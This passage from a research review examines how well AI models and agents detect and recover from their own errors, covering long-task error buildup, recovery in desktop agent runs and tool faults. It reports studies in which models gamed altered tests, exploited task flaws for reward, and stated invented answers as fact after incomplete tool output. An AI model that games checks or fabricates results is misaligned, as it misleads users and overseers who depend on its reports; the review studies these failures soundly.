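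Tests that GPT-5.6 wrote itself raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to only 85.7 percent, about half the gain from official tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, its own tests raised its score from 61.6 to 62.3 percent, while official tests raised it to 73.4 percent, so the model could repair many more of its errors than its own tests revealed. A typical Pro task has three official tests for the behavior that needs fixing, compared with one in Verified, and Tao and colleagues suggest that a generated test focused on one behavior may miss the others.

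### Passing tests without fixing the fault

A loop that rewards passing tests can also lead a model to satisfy the tests without doing what the user asked. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. They told models to follow the description, so a model could pass the tests only by violating that instruction.

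More capable models generally gamed the tests more often on the tasks based on SWE-bench. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks in one version and 54 percent in another. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gamed the tests less often than the older, weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The setting also made a large difference. GPT-5's rate was 2.9 percent, rather than 76 percent, on short, self-contained problems with the same kind of altered test. Its rate on the other version fell from 54 to 9 percent when it could stop and flag a faulty task for a person.

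Later results also point to training rather than size. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate at which models exploited flaws in a task ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety testing, notes that V3's rate was only 0.6 percent. The review warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games with planted flaws, found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

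In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests used several features together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones, which is the opposite of the trend in ImpossibleBench.

ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when no honest solution can pass the tests, whereas SpecBench tasks do have honest solutions, which a stronger model is more likely to find. SpecBench's measure also counts both deliberate gaming and honest but incomplete work, such as features that work separately but fail together.

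Extra rounds of feedback did not solve the problem in either study. In ImpossibleBench, allowing repeated submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised the rate of gaming on impossible tasks from 33 to 38 percent. In SpecBench, the gap between results on visible and hidden tests persisted as agents kept refining their programs, and in several settings it grew.

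## How errors build up over long tasks

An agent may need only a few steps to debug a short program but hundreds to build an application or carry out a research project, where one unrepaired error may ruin the result. Larger models get through more steps before their first error, but their errors still lead to new ones. Thinking does more than size to prevent this, though not on every kind of task.

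### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. To find the length at which its success rate falls to *s*, set *p*^*n* = *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

A model with a step accuracy of 98 percent has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.5 percent, about 138. When the step accuracy *p* is close to 1, the task length that gives a 50 percent chance of success is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles that length.

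*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent hardly shows on a short test, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete. The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a gloomier lesson from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

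Models can still complete long chains of exact steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. If a model can't recover from errors, it needs about 99.65 percent accuracy per step to have even a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of that length. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by having the model repeat basic operations and keep the most common answer, so its success was partly due to this voting method.

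The formula leaves out recovery. A simple way to add it is to suppose that a model makes an error on a share *e* of steps and recovers from a share *r* of those errors. Only unrecovered errors ruin the task, so *e*(1 − *r*) takes the place of 1 − *p*:

*n* = ln(*s*)/ln(1 − *e*(1 − *r*)).

The table shows the resulting lengths for a model that makes an error on 2 percent of steps.

| Errors recovered | Unrecovered errors per 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
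|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 34 | 11 |
| 50% | 10 | 69 | 22 |
| 90% | 2 | 346 | 111 |

This extension is an illustration rather than a measured law. It assumes that every step is equally risky, that one error does not make another more likely, that the model is equally likely to recover from any error, and that recovery takes no extra steps. The last assumption matters least here. If each recovery took five more steps with the same risks, the 346 steps would fall to about 315.

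The formula also shows why the length of the tasks a model can complete is poor evidence of self-correction. A model that makes an error on 2 percent of steps and recovers from half of those errors can complete tasks of the same length as a model that makes an error on 1 percent of steps and never recovers.

### Larger models last longer

To measure these lengths directly, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and reports the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without thinking first.

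The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, so larger models had little room to improve on a single step. Yet the larger models completed clearly more turns before their chance of having made no errors fell below 50 percent. The gains did not seem to shrink with size, although four sizes in one family and three in the other are too few to establish a scaling law.

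Even the best of these models, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. By the length formula, a model with a constant step accuracy of about 95.5 percent would do the same, but Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the first turn was near perfect. The models could easily look up numbers and add two numbers, but they had more trouble when they also had to carry a total forward from turn to turn.

The experiment is good evidence that larger models make fewer errors on a long task, because the models in each family belong to the same generation. It doesn't show whether they also correct more errors, because the measured length ends at the first mistake. A model that made a mistake and then returned to the right total would get no credit for recovering. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and note that self-correction could extend the length where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo.

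### How earlier errors lead to new ones

The length formula assumes constant accuracy, but the models' accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because a wrong total makes every later total wrong. Accuracy also fell when Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so that a model that correctly added 5 to a wrong total was marked correct for that turn.

One possible cause is that the model has more text to read in later turns. Another is self-conditioning, which is a model's tendency to make more errors when the text it reads contains its earlier errors. Both grow together in an ordinary run, so the researchers separated them by rewriting the conversation:

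1. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format.
2. They varied the share of wrong answers in this history, from none to all of them.
3. They had the model answer a late turn, such as turn 100, and checked whether it updated the previous total correctly.

If a model is less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contains no errors, the length of the text must be the cause. If its accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers in the history rises, the errors must be causing the further drop, because the length has not changed.

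Both effects appeared. Larger models handled long tasks better, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But these models became less accurate as the researchers planted more errors in it. The paper states in one caption that size increases self-conditioning, and in the main text only that size does not reduce it. The weaker claim is safer, because a model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more accuracy.

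Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training models to predict text. This training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes may be another mistake. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains correct examples to imitate. Larger models are better at this imitation, which would explain why increasing model size does not reduce self-conditioning.

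*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same two effects in long written answers. Changing the share of earlier text that was correct affected the accuracy of what followed. Accuracy also fell as the earlier text got longer when its share of errors stayed the same.

### What thinking changes

Thinking removed self-conditioning on the running-sum task. When the Qwen3 models could think before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task rather than produce the most likely continuation of the text. Another possible reason they give is that the model may give less weight to its history, since its thinking about each turn did not refer back to its earlier answers. If so, the models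 avoided the influence of their errors without finding and fixing them.

Simpler remedies helped less or had drawbacks. Asking the model to recheck its previous total before each update helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. Rechecking made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which often made mistakes during the check itself. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped Gemma 3 12B considerably, but an agent can do this only when it no longer needs the earlier information.

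Thinking also let models do much more in one turn. The researchers measured how many words each model could add up at once with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, which has about 670 billion parameters, could not manage more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Larger Qwen3 models still lasted for more turns than smaller ones when they had to think through ten words in each turn.

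Thinking gives less protection on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a wrong solution, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 132 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Points lost |
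|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.0 | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.2 | 35.7 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8 | 27.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.4 |
| Nemotron 7B | 51.6 | 35.3 | 16.3 |
| Nemotron 32B | 66.8 | 49.4 | 17.4 |

The larger model lost fewer points in only one of the three families. The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did much better. On four sets of competition mathematics, they never lost more than about 6 points after reading one wrong solution. They differ from the others in training as well as size, so this doesn't show that size was the reason.

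Even when told outright that a solution was wrong, the models wrote new solutions to number puzzles that were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were. This resembles the anchoring that Verma saw in small coding models.

These findings are consistent with the running-sum result because the two experiments test different things. In the running sum, a thinking model can do the next simple addition without studying its past answers. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the wrong solution was for the same problem the model had to solve, and the instructions made the model read it closely. An agent's history can contain both kinds of error, such as old slips that no longer matter and a mistaken theory of why a program crashes.

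### Errors that persist

An early error can ruin a long task even if it doesn't cause any more errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this by having Qwen3 8B, with thinking off, process a ledger of 400 simple records. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, add two numbers and check whether the record's code had appeared before.

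The model never lost count in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's own output by 10, about 100 steps into a run. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Sinha and colleagues' scoring for separate updates would count continuing from the wrong count as correct, because each new count is one more than the last, but the user would still get the wrong total. The model could count almost perfectly and use a correction from outside, but it did not notice the error by itself.

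The ledger also shows why one number for step accuracy can be misleading. The error rate for spotting repeated codes rose from about 0.2 percent per step in the first half of the run to 1.1 percent in the second, partly because some of the later repeats referred to records much further back. The error rate for the count stayed at zero. If an agent's task depends on several such abilities, the one that degrades fastest may determine how far the agent gets.

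Sinha and colleagues tested whether self-conditioning matters outside such artificial tasks by reading descriptions of failed agent runs from three benchmarks. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of those mistakes. By their estimate, something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text. The figure was 33 percent for WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 20 percent for GAIA, whose questions call for web searches and other tools.

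These figures are suggestive at best. An agent may repeat an action because it has no better idea, not because it is copying its earlier actions, and the two look alike in a record of the run. The researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. They also looked only at failed runs, so their percentages don't show how often agents made an early mistake and still succeeded.

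### The half-life model

Most real tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps, but they can be measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents mainly on software tasks, uses this measure to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. If *T* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

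*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

This is the length formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50 percent of one-hour tasks, 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6.25 percent of four-hour tasks. The 80 percent horizon is about 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For 99 percent success, the task must be about 1/70 as long as for 50 percent.

Ord found that such curves fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curves, which have one more adjustable number. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

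People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had been constant over time, they would have succeeded at about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier failures. But the human data also mixed people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if nobody repaired anything.

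Later results fit the half-life model less well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. METR (2026) estimated horizons of about 12 hours at 50 percent success and about 70 minutes at 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured 50 percent horizon in March 2026. With the same 50 percent horizon and a constant risk of failure, the 80 percent horizon would have been almost four hours.

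### What a flatter curve can reveal about recovery

The success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 appears to fall below 80 percent on fairly short tasks, then decline slowly as tasks get longer. A natural explanation is that the risk of failure falls during a task, perhaps because an agent that has gotten through the early stages can fix later problems.

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the risk to change:

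*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*).

Here *λ* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. As the task goes on, the risk per minute stays constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated that *k* was below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this as evidence against a constant risk.

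More powerful models had a lower overall risk, but *k* did not change consistently with model size. Hamilton took this as a hint that scaling reduces errors without giving models the human ability to become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But models can get better at recovering from errors without *k* changing. In the earlier table, recovering from 90 percent of errors makes the task lengths at 50 and 80 percent success both ten times longer, so their ratio stays at 0.32. The curve flattens only if something lowers the risk later in the task, such as recovery becoming more likely.

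Differences between tasks can also flatten the curve, even if the agent never recovers from an error. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's overall success rate is 80 percent on 40-minute tasks and 50 percent on three-hour tasks, so the ratio of the two task lengths is 0.22. The curve is flatter than either half-life curve because, as tasks get longer, more of the agent's successes come from the tasks with the 16-hour half-life.

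Real tasks differ in how hard they are for a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all those tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

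Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if a curve of the type METR uses has an 80 percent horizon that is at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, a mix of tasks with constant risks could have produced it. A mix of tasks whose risk rises as they go on could have produced it too. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.10, so its curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk.

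The flatness is also uncertain. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its estimates, explained that both horizons come from one fitted curve with two parameters. Better results on very long tasks can therefore lower the 80 percent horizon. Failures on very easy tasks also have a large effect. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon rose to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, although results were unchanged on the long tasks where recovery should matter most.

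METR also tried giving every model's curve the same steepness, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting each model separately. The data therefore don't clearly show that Claude Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve than other models.

Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a comparable two-hour task succeeds. If the risk falls, the second hour is safer than the first, so the two-hour run should succeed more often than both one-hour runs do, and if the risk rises, it should succeed less often.

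Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that risk falls within tasks. In the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising risk for five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the results for all ten leading models were compatible with a constant risk.

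The method relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. For example, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and a long task must behave like a shorter one that continues. An apparent rise in risk could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than human working time increases. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths and planting errors in some of the runs, which could separate recovery from self-conditioning and from differences between tasks.

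## Recovery from errors in real agent runs

Researchers can measure recovery more directly by reading records of agents' runs and counting the errors the agents got past. In the most detailed comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left fewer errors unrecovered than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made fewer errors and recovered from a larger share of them, and making fewer errors contributed somewhat more to the difference. Larger models also do better when every agent faces the same planted errors, but it is unclear whether recovery improves faster than general ability. Even strong agents often miss problems that don't produce an error message.

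### Labeling the errors

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 runs in which agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725. In 986 of the runs, agents used browsers, document editors, spreadsheets and other desktop programs. In the other 273, GPT-5 worked on websites.

Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, first labeled the runs independently. For each error, they recorded when it began, when the agent noticed it (if the record showed this) and when the agent recovered. They also had to state what visible result would count as a recovery. Failed attempts to fix an error counted as part of that error, but an error that came back after a recovery counted as a new one.

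Three researchers then checked every label. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels and explanations while checking, so they may have overlooked some errors that both models missed.

Agents usually recovered quickly or not at all. On shared desktop tasks, the newer Claude model recovered more often but not faster, since the median recovery took two steps for each of the three models tested. Agents typically noticed an error about one step after making it, but the time they took to fix it varied much more, and the slowest recovery took 78 steps. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly noticed the error.

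### Fewer errors and better recovery

The table shows the results on desktop tasks. The shared tasks are those on which all three models made errors.

| Model | Runs | Errors per run | Errors recovered (%) | Recovered on shared tasks (%) | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9 | 64.4 | 0.35 |
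| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9 | 52.7 | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also about 20 points on the shared tasks, which is evidence that it didn't recover more often just because it made its errors on easier tasks. The two models may still have made different kinds of errors on the same task. Kimi K2.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 15 points to 9 on the shared tasks, so some of that lead probably did come from easier tasks.

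The newer Claude model made 0.52 times as many errors per run as the older one, and it failed to recover from 34.1 percent of them, compared with 54.4 percent for the older model. Together, these changes left about a third as many unrecovered errors per run (0.52 × 0.63 ≈ 0.33).

Making fewer errors contributed somewhat more to this improvement than recovering from a larger share of them. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made as few errors as it did but recovered at the old rate, it would have left 0.55 errors per run unrecovered. If it had made as many errors as before but recovered at the new rate, it would have left 0.66. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up to the total, fewer errors account for 58 percent of the improvement and better recovery for 42 percent.

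The difference between 58 and 42 percent could be due to chance. It may also depend on which runs Duan and colleagues removed for incomplete or inconsistent labels. They removed 56 of 360 runs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21 of 360 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the removed runs had more errors than usual, errors per run fell by more than the table shows.

The number of errors an agent leaves behind depends on how many it makes as well as the share it recovers from. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors, so the two left about the same number behind.

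These results compare model generations, not sizes, and Anthropic has not disclosed the sizes of its two models. GPT-5 recovered from only 32.8 percent of its errors on websites, but it ran different tasks in a different harness, and annotators had no screenshots in which to see a recovery.

### Recovery and finishing the task

Agents made at least one error in 727 runs. They completed the task in 60.0 percent of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent where they recovered from only some, and 20.6 percent where they recovered from none.

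The groups in these figures aren't comparable, so the figures don't show that partial recovery is worthless or how much recovering from an error raises the chance of success. A run can have partial recovery only if it contains at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain just one. An easy task also makes both recovery and success more likely.

About a fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded, so an unrecovered error does not always ruin a task, contrary to what the simple recovery formula for long tasks assumes. Forty percent of the runs with full recovery failed, perhaps because the agent ran out of steps or because the annotators missed an error.

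After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5 percent of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another explanation is that an agent that recovers from an error can already handle errors of that type, and would probably have recovered from the later ones anyway.

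### How failures have changed

An older comparison also suggests that newer models respond better to their mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model trained to reason. GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in 2.

One debugging task shows the difference between repeating an action and adapting. GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and tried many times to fix the resulting error before giving up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also damaged a file through a series of bad edits, but it then rewrote the whole file, which worked.

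The harness may explain part of the improvement. METR ran GPT-4 in a simple harness that carried out one proposed action at a time. The harness for o1 had the model propose six actions and score them, then carried out the best one, which could have filtered out some repeats. Also, o1 succeeded at more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

Giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it was more common in o1's failed runs (16 of 32) than in GPT-4's (8 of 31). All the models METR tested had difficulty telling whether their solution was right when the task gave no clear feedback.

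Weak checking remains a problem for much newer agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on long desktop tasks. The agents could generally operate the programs and write code. They failed more often by missing information, acting on an outdated view of the screen, checking their work poorly or losing track of the task's requirements over hundreds of steps, and few of these failures would produce an error message.

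### The same errors for every agent

Agents make different errors in ordinary runs, so Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, made agents continue from the same mistakes. They collected failed desktop runs from 12 agents. Experts identified the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The test software replays a run through the bad action and up to five steps beyond it, then lets a new agent take over. It presents the earlier steps in the new agent's own format, as if that agent had taken them.

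The table shows results for two model families. An agent counts as noticing the error if it recognizes the error in its first written thought after taking over. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks completed when the agent took over one or five steps after the error.

| Model | Noticed the error (%) | Success after one step | Success after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA 7B | 46.3 | 30.3 | 19.0 |
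| OpenCUA 32B | 50.3 | 37.2 | 25.9 |
| RoTS 7B | 51.9 | 36.6 | 26.7 |
| RoTS 32B | 58.8 | 41.8 | 33.2 |

The larger model in each family noticed more errors and completed more tasks, but larger models are also better at desktop tasks in general. On an ordinary desktop benchmark, OpenCUA 32B succeeded 1.2 times as often as OpenCUA 7B. The ratio was also 1.2 when the models took over one step after a planted error, and 1.4 when they took over five steps after it. For RoTS, the ratio was 1.3 on the ordinary benchmark, 1.1 one step after an error, and 1.2 five steps after. Recovery therefore did not consistently improve more with size than ordinary performance did.

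Training models to recover from errors had as large an effect as increasing their size. Bu and colleagues made the RoTS models by training Qwen2.5-VL on 800,000 examples, a tenth of which show an agent reflecting on an error. RoTS 7B slightly outperformed OpenCUA 32B at detecting errors and at recovering after five steps.

The two families differ in other ways, and Bu and colleagues were testing their own models. A more controlled experiment kept the training set at 100,000 examples and changed only the 10,000 that involved reflection. When these examples came from agents' errors instead of people's, the trained model detected 26.6 percent of planted errors, compared with 17.2 percent, and completed 19.5 percent of tasks, compared with 11.5 percent. But when reflective examples made up 30 percent of the training data, the model did worse on ordinary tasks than when trained with none.

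Noticing an error is also not enough to recover from it. GPT-5.1 noticed about 34 percent of the errors, whether it worked alone or with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds where to click. When it took over a run five steps after the error, it completed 11.2 percent of tasks alone and 29.1 percent with Jedi-7B.

Some kinds of error are much harder to recover from than others. Agents succeeded in 43.1 percent of cases after clicking the wrong button or menu item, but in only 12.7 percent after working on the wrong file, cells or slide. As with correction rates, an agent's recovery rate can therefore change with the mix of errors, even if its skill stays the same.

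### When tools fail

Sometimes a tool causes the original fault, and the agent makes a mistake only if it accepts the bad result and builds on it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how six models handle such faults by planting one in each run. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout, while others returned a believable but wrong value.

Agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs where the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent of runs where it returned a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs where the tool had worked correctly. Kraishan tested two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 with an extra instruction to check every result, but the instruction made no clear difference.

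Models trained to reason did not recover more often than ordinary models from the same families. They noticed problems 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it after the tool's reply, so problems that a model recognized but did not mention were missed. The recovery measure was also noisy, because two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time.

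Agents rarely got stuck the way GPT-4 had in METR's sample. After a fault, they made the same call three or more times in a row in at most 1.8 percent of runs. But each fault occurred only once, so agents had less reason to repeat a call than they would if it failed every time.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compare model sizes more cleanly, because two of their four agents used models of different sizes from the same generation, Llama 3.1. The agents worked on 30 tasks with files, databases and web requests, under nine kinds of tool fault. Each task had another route to the answer. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

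| Model | Correct answer | Reported failure or gave no result | Wrong answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |

The larger Llama gave more correct answers and fewer invented ones. Some of this advantage comes from general skill at the tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the ability to recover from errors.

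Incomplete data caused the most invented answers. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3 percent of runs with incomplete data. When a file was locked, they did so in only 15.3 percent of runs and usually reported that they could not get the data. Agents invented answers 8.3 percentage points more often when they did not write out their reasoning.

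An agent that can't recover should at least stop and say so, and more capable agents are not always better at this. When Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to give a correct answer, it stated a wrong one about half the time, compared with about a third for Llama 3.1 8B and about a sixth for DeepSeek-V4. Benchmarks that score only completed tasks give no credit for stopping. *AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses this with legitimate tasks in which the agent should stop, including some that become impossible or harmful partway through.

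In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) argue that recovery does not depend simply on model size. They found that one formula, based on an agent's success rate and costs, predicted its losses after tool failures for four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. This doesn't rule out an effect of size, because the formula could hold at every size even if larger models succeeded more often. The four models also came from different families, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

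*When Tools Fail* (2026) measured the effect of scale more directly, using generated tasks with planted tool faults. Larger models coped with faults better, but this ability improved 3.66 times more slowly with scale than performance on ordinary tasks. The exact ratio depends on how the benchmark scores each ability, and the generated tasks are more orderly than real work. Still, the result is evidence that recovery from tool faults can lag behind general ability as models grow.

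## Whether the gains come from size, training or thinking

Newer models correct themselves better than older ones in several comparisons, but a new release usually changes size, training and thinking together. Experiments that change one of these at a time give the clearest evidence for training. One model made its answers worse when it revised them, but after training it improved them, with no change in size. More pretraining helps models recover from wrong reasoning, though much less when the errors are their own. Longer thinking can help or hurt. The controlled experiments on size mostly test whether models complete tasks, not whether they correct mistakes.

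### Pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the AI company Essential AI, tested whether models learn to correct errors before any reinforcement learning. It used 40 published checkpoints, or copies saved during pretraining, of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters from the open OLMo-2 family.

Each prompt contained a problem and a worked solution with a small planted mistake that led to a wrong answer. The prompt ended with the word "Wait," and the model continued from there. The problems covered mathematics, code, logic and trivia. Any correct final answer counted as a recovery, whether or not the model mentioned the mistake.

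Accuracy rose with pretraining compute on all six sets of problems. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute averaged 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With more compute, the models also pointed out the mistake more often, and on math problems most of the improvement came from answers that pointed it out.

To find out what "Wait," contributed, the researchers also tried leaving it out and replacing it with "Wait, I made a mistake". Later checkpoints recovered more often even without the word. Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed the formula

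accuracy = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *s*,

where *e* is the share of answers in which the model points out a mistake, *m* is its accuracy when the prompt admits a mistake, and *s* is its accuracy without "Wait," when it doesn't mention one. A model that pointed out the mistake therefore did about as well as one whose prompt had already admitted it.

The trend was much weaker for the models' own errors. This test used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. The correlation between compute and accuracy averaged about 0.36 and was only 0.09 on trivia. The correlation between compute and pointing out a mistake averaged about 0.72. The models seem to have learned to question their wrong answers before they learned to correct them. But every solution in the experiment was wrong, so a model that had learned only to express doubt after "Wait," would show the same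 trend in pointing out mistakes.

Compute in this experiment combines model size and the amount of training text. In a separate test of six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models also recovered from planted errors more often. Larger models are better at solving such problems from scratch, which could explain much of the improvement.

### Why examples of corrections are not enough

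Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to revise their answers. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of a set of MATH problems on its first attempt but only 41.4 percent after revising. It corrected about 10 percent of its wrong answers and changed 30 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

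Fine-tuning the model on its own successful corrections raised the loss from revising to 14.2 points, up from 11.2. Every example changed the answer, so the model had no examples of when to leave one alone. Adding examples in which the original and revised answers were both right turned the loss into a gain of 0.4 points.

Pairing the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems produced a gain of 1.8 points. Adding examples with two right answers eliminated the gain, and revision no longer corrected any wrong answers or made any right answers wrong.

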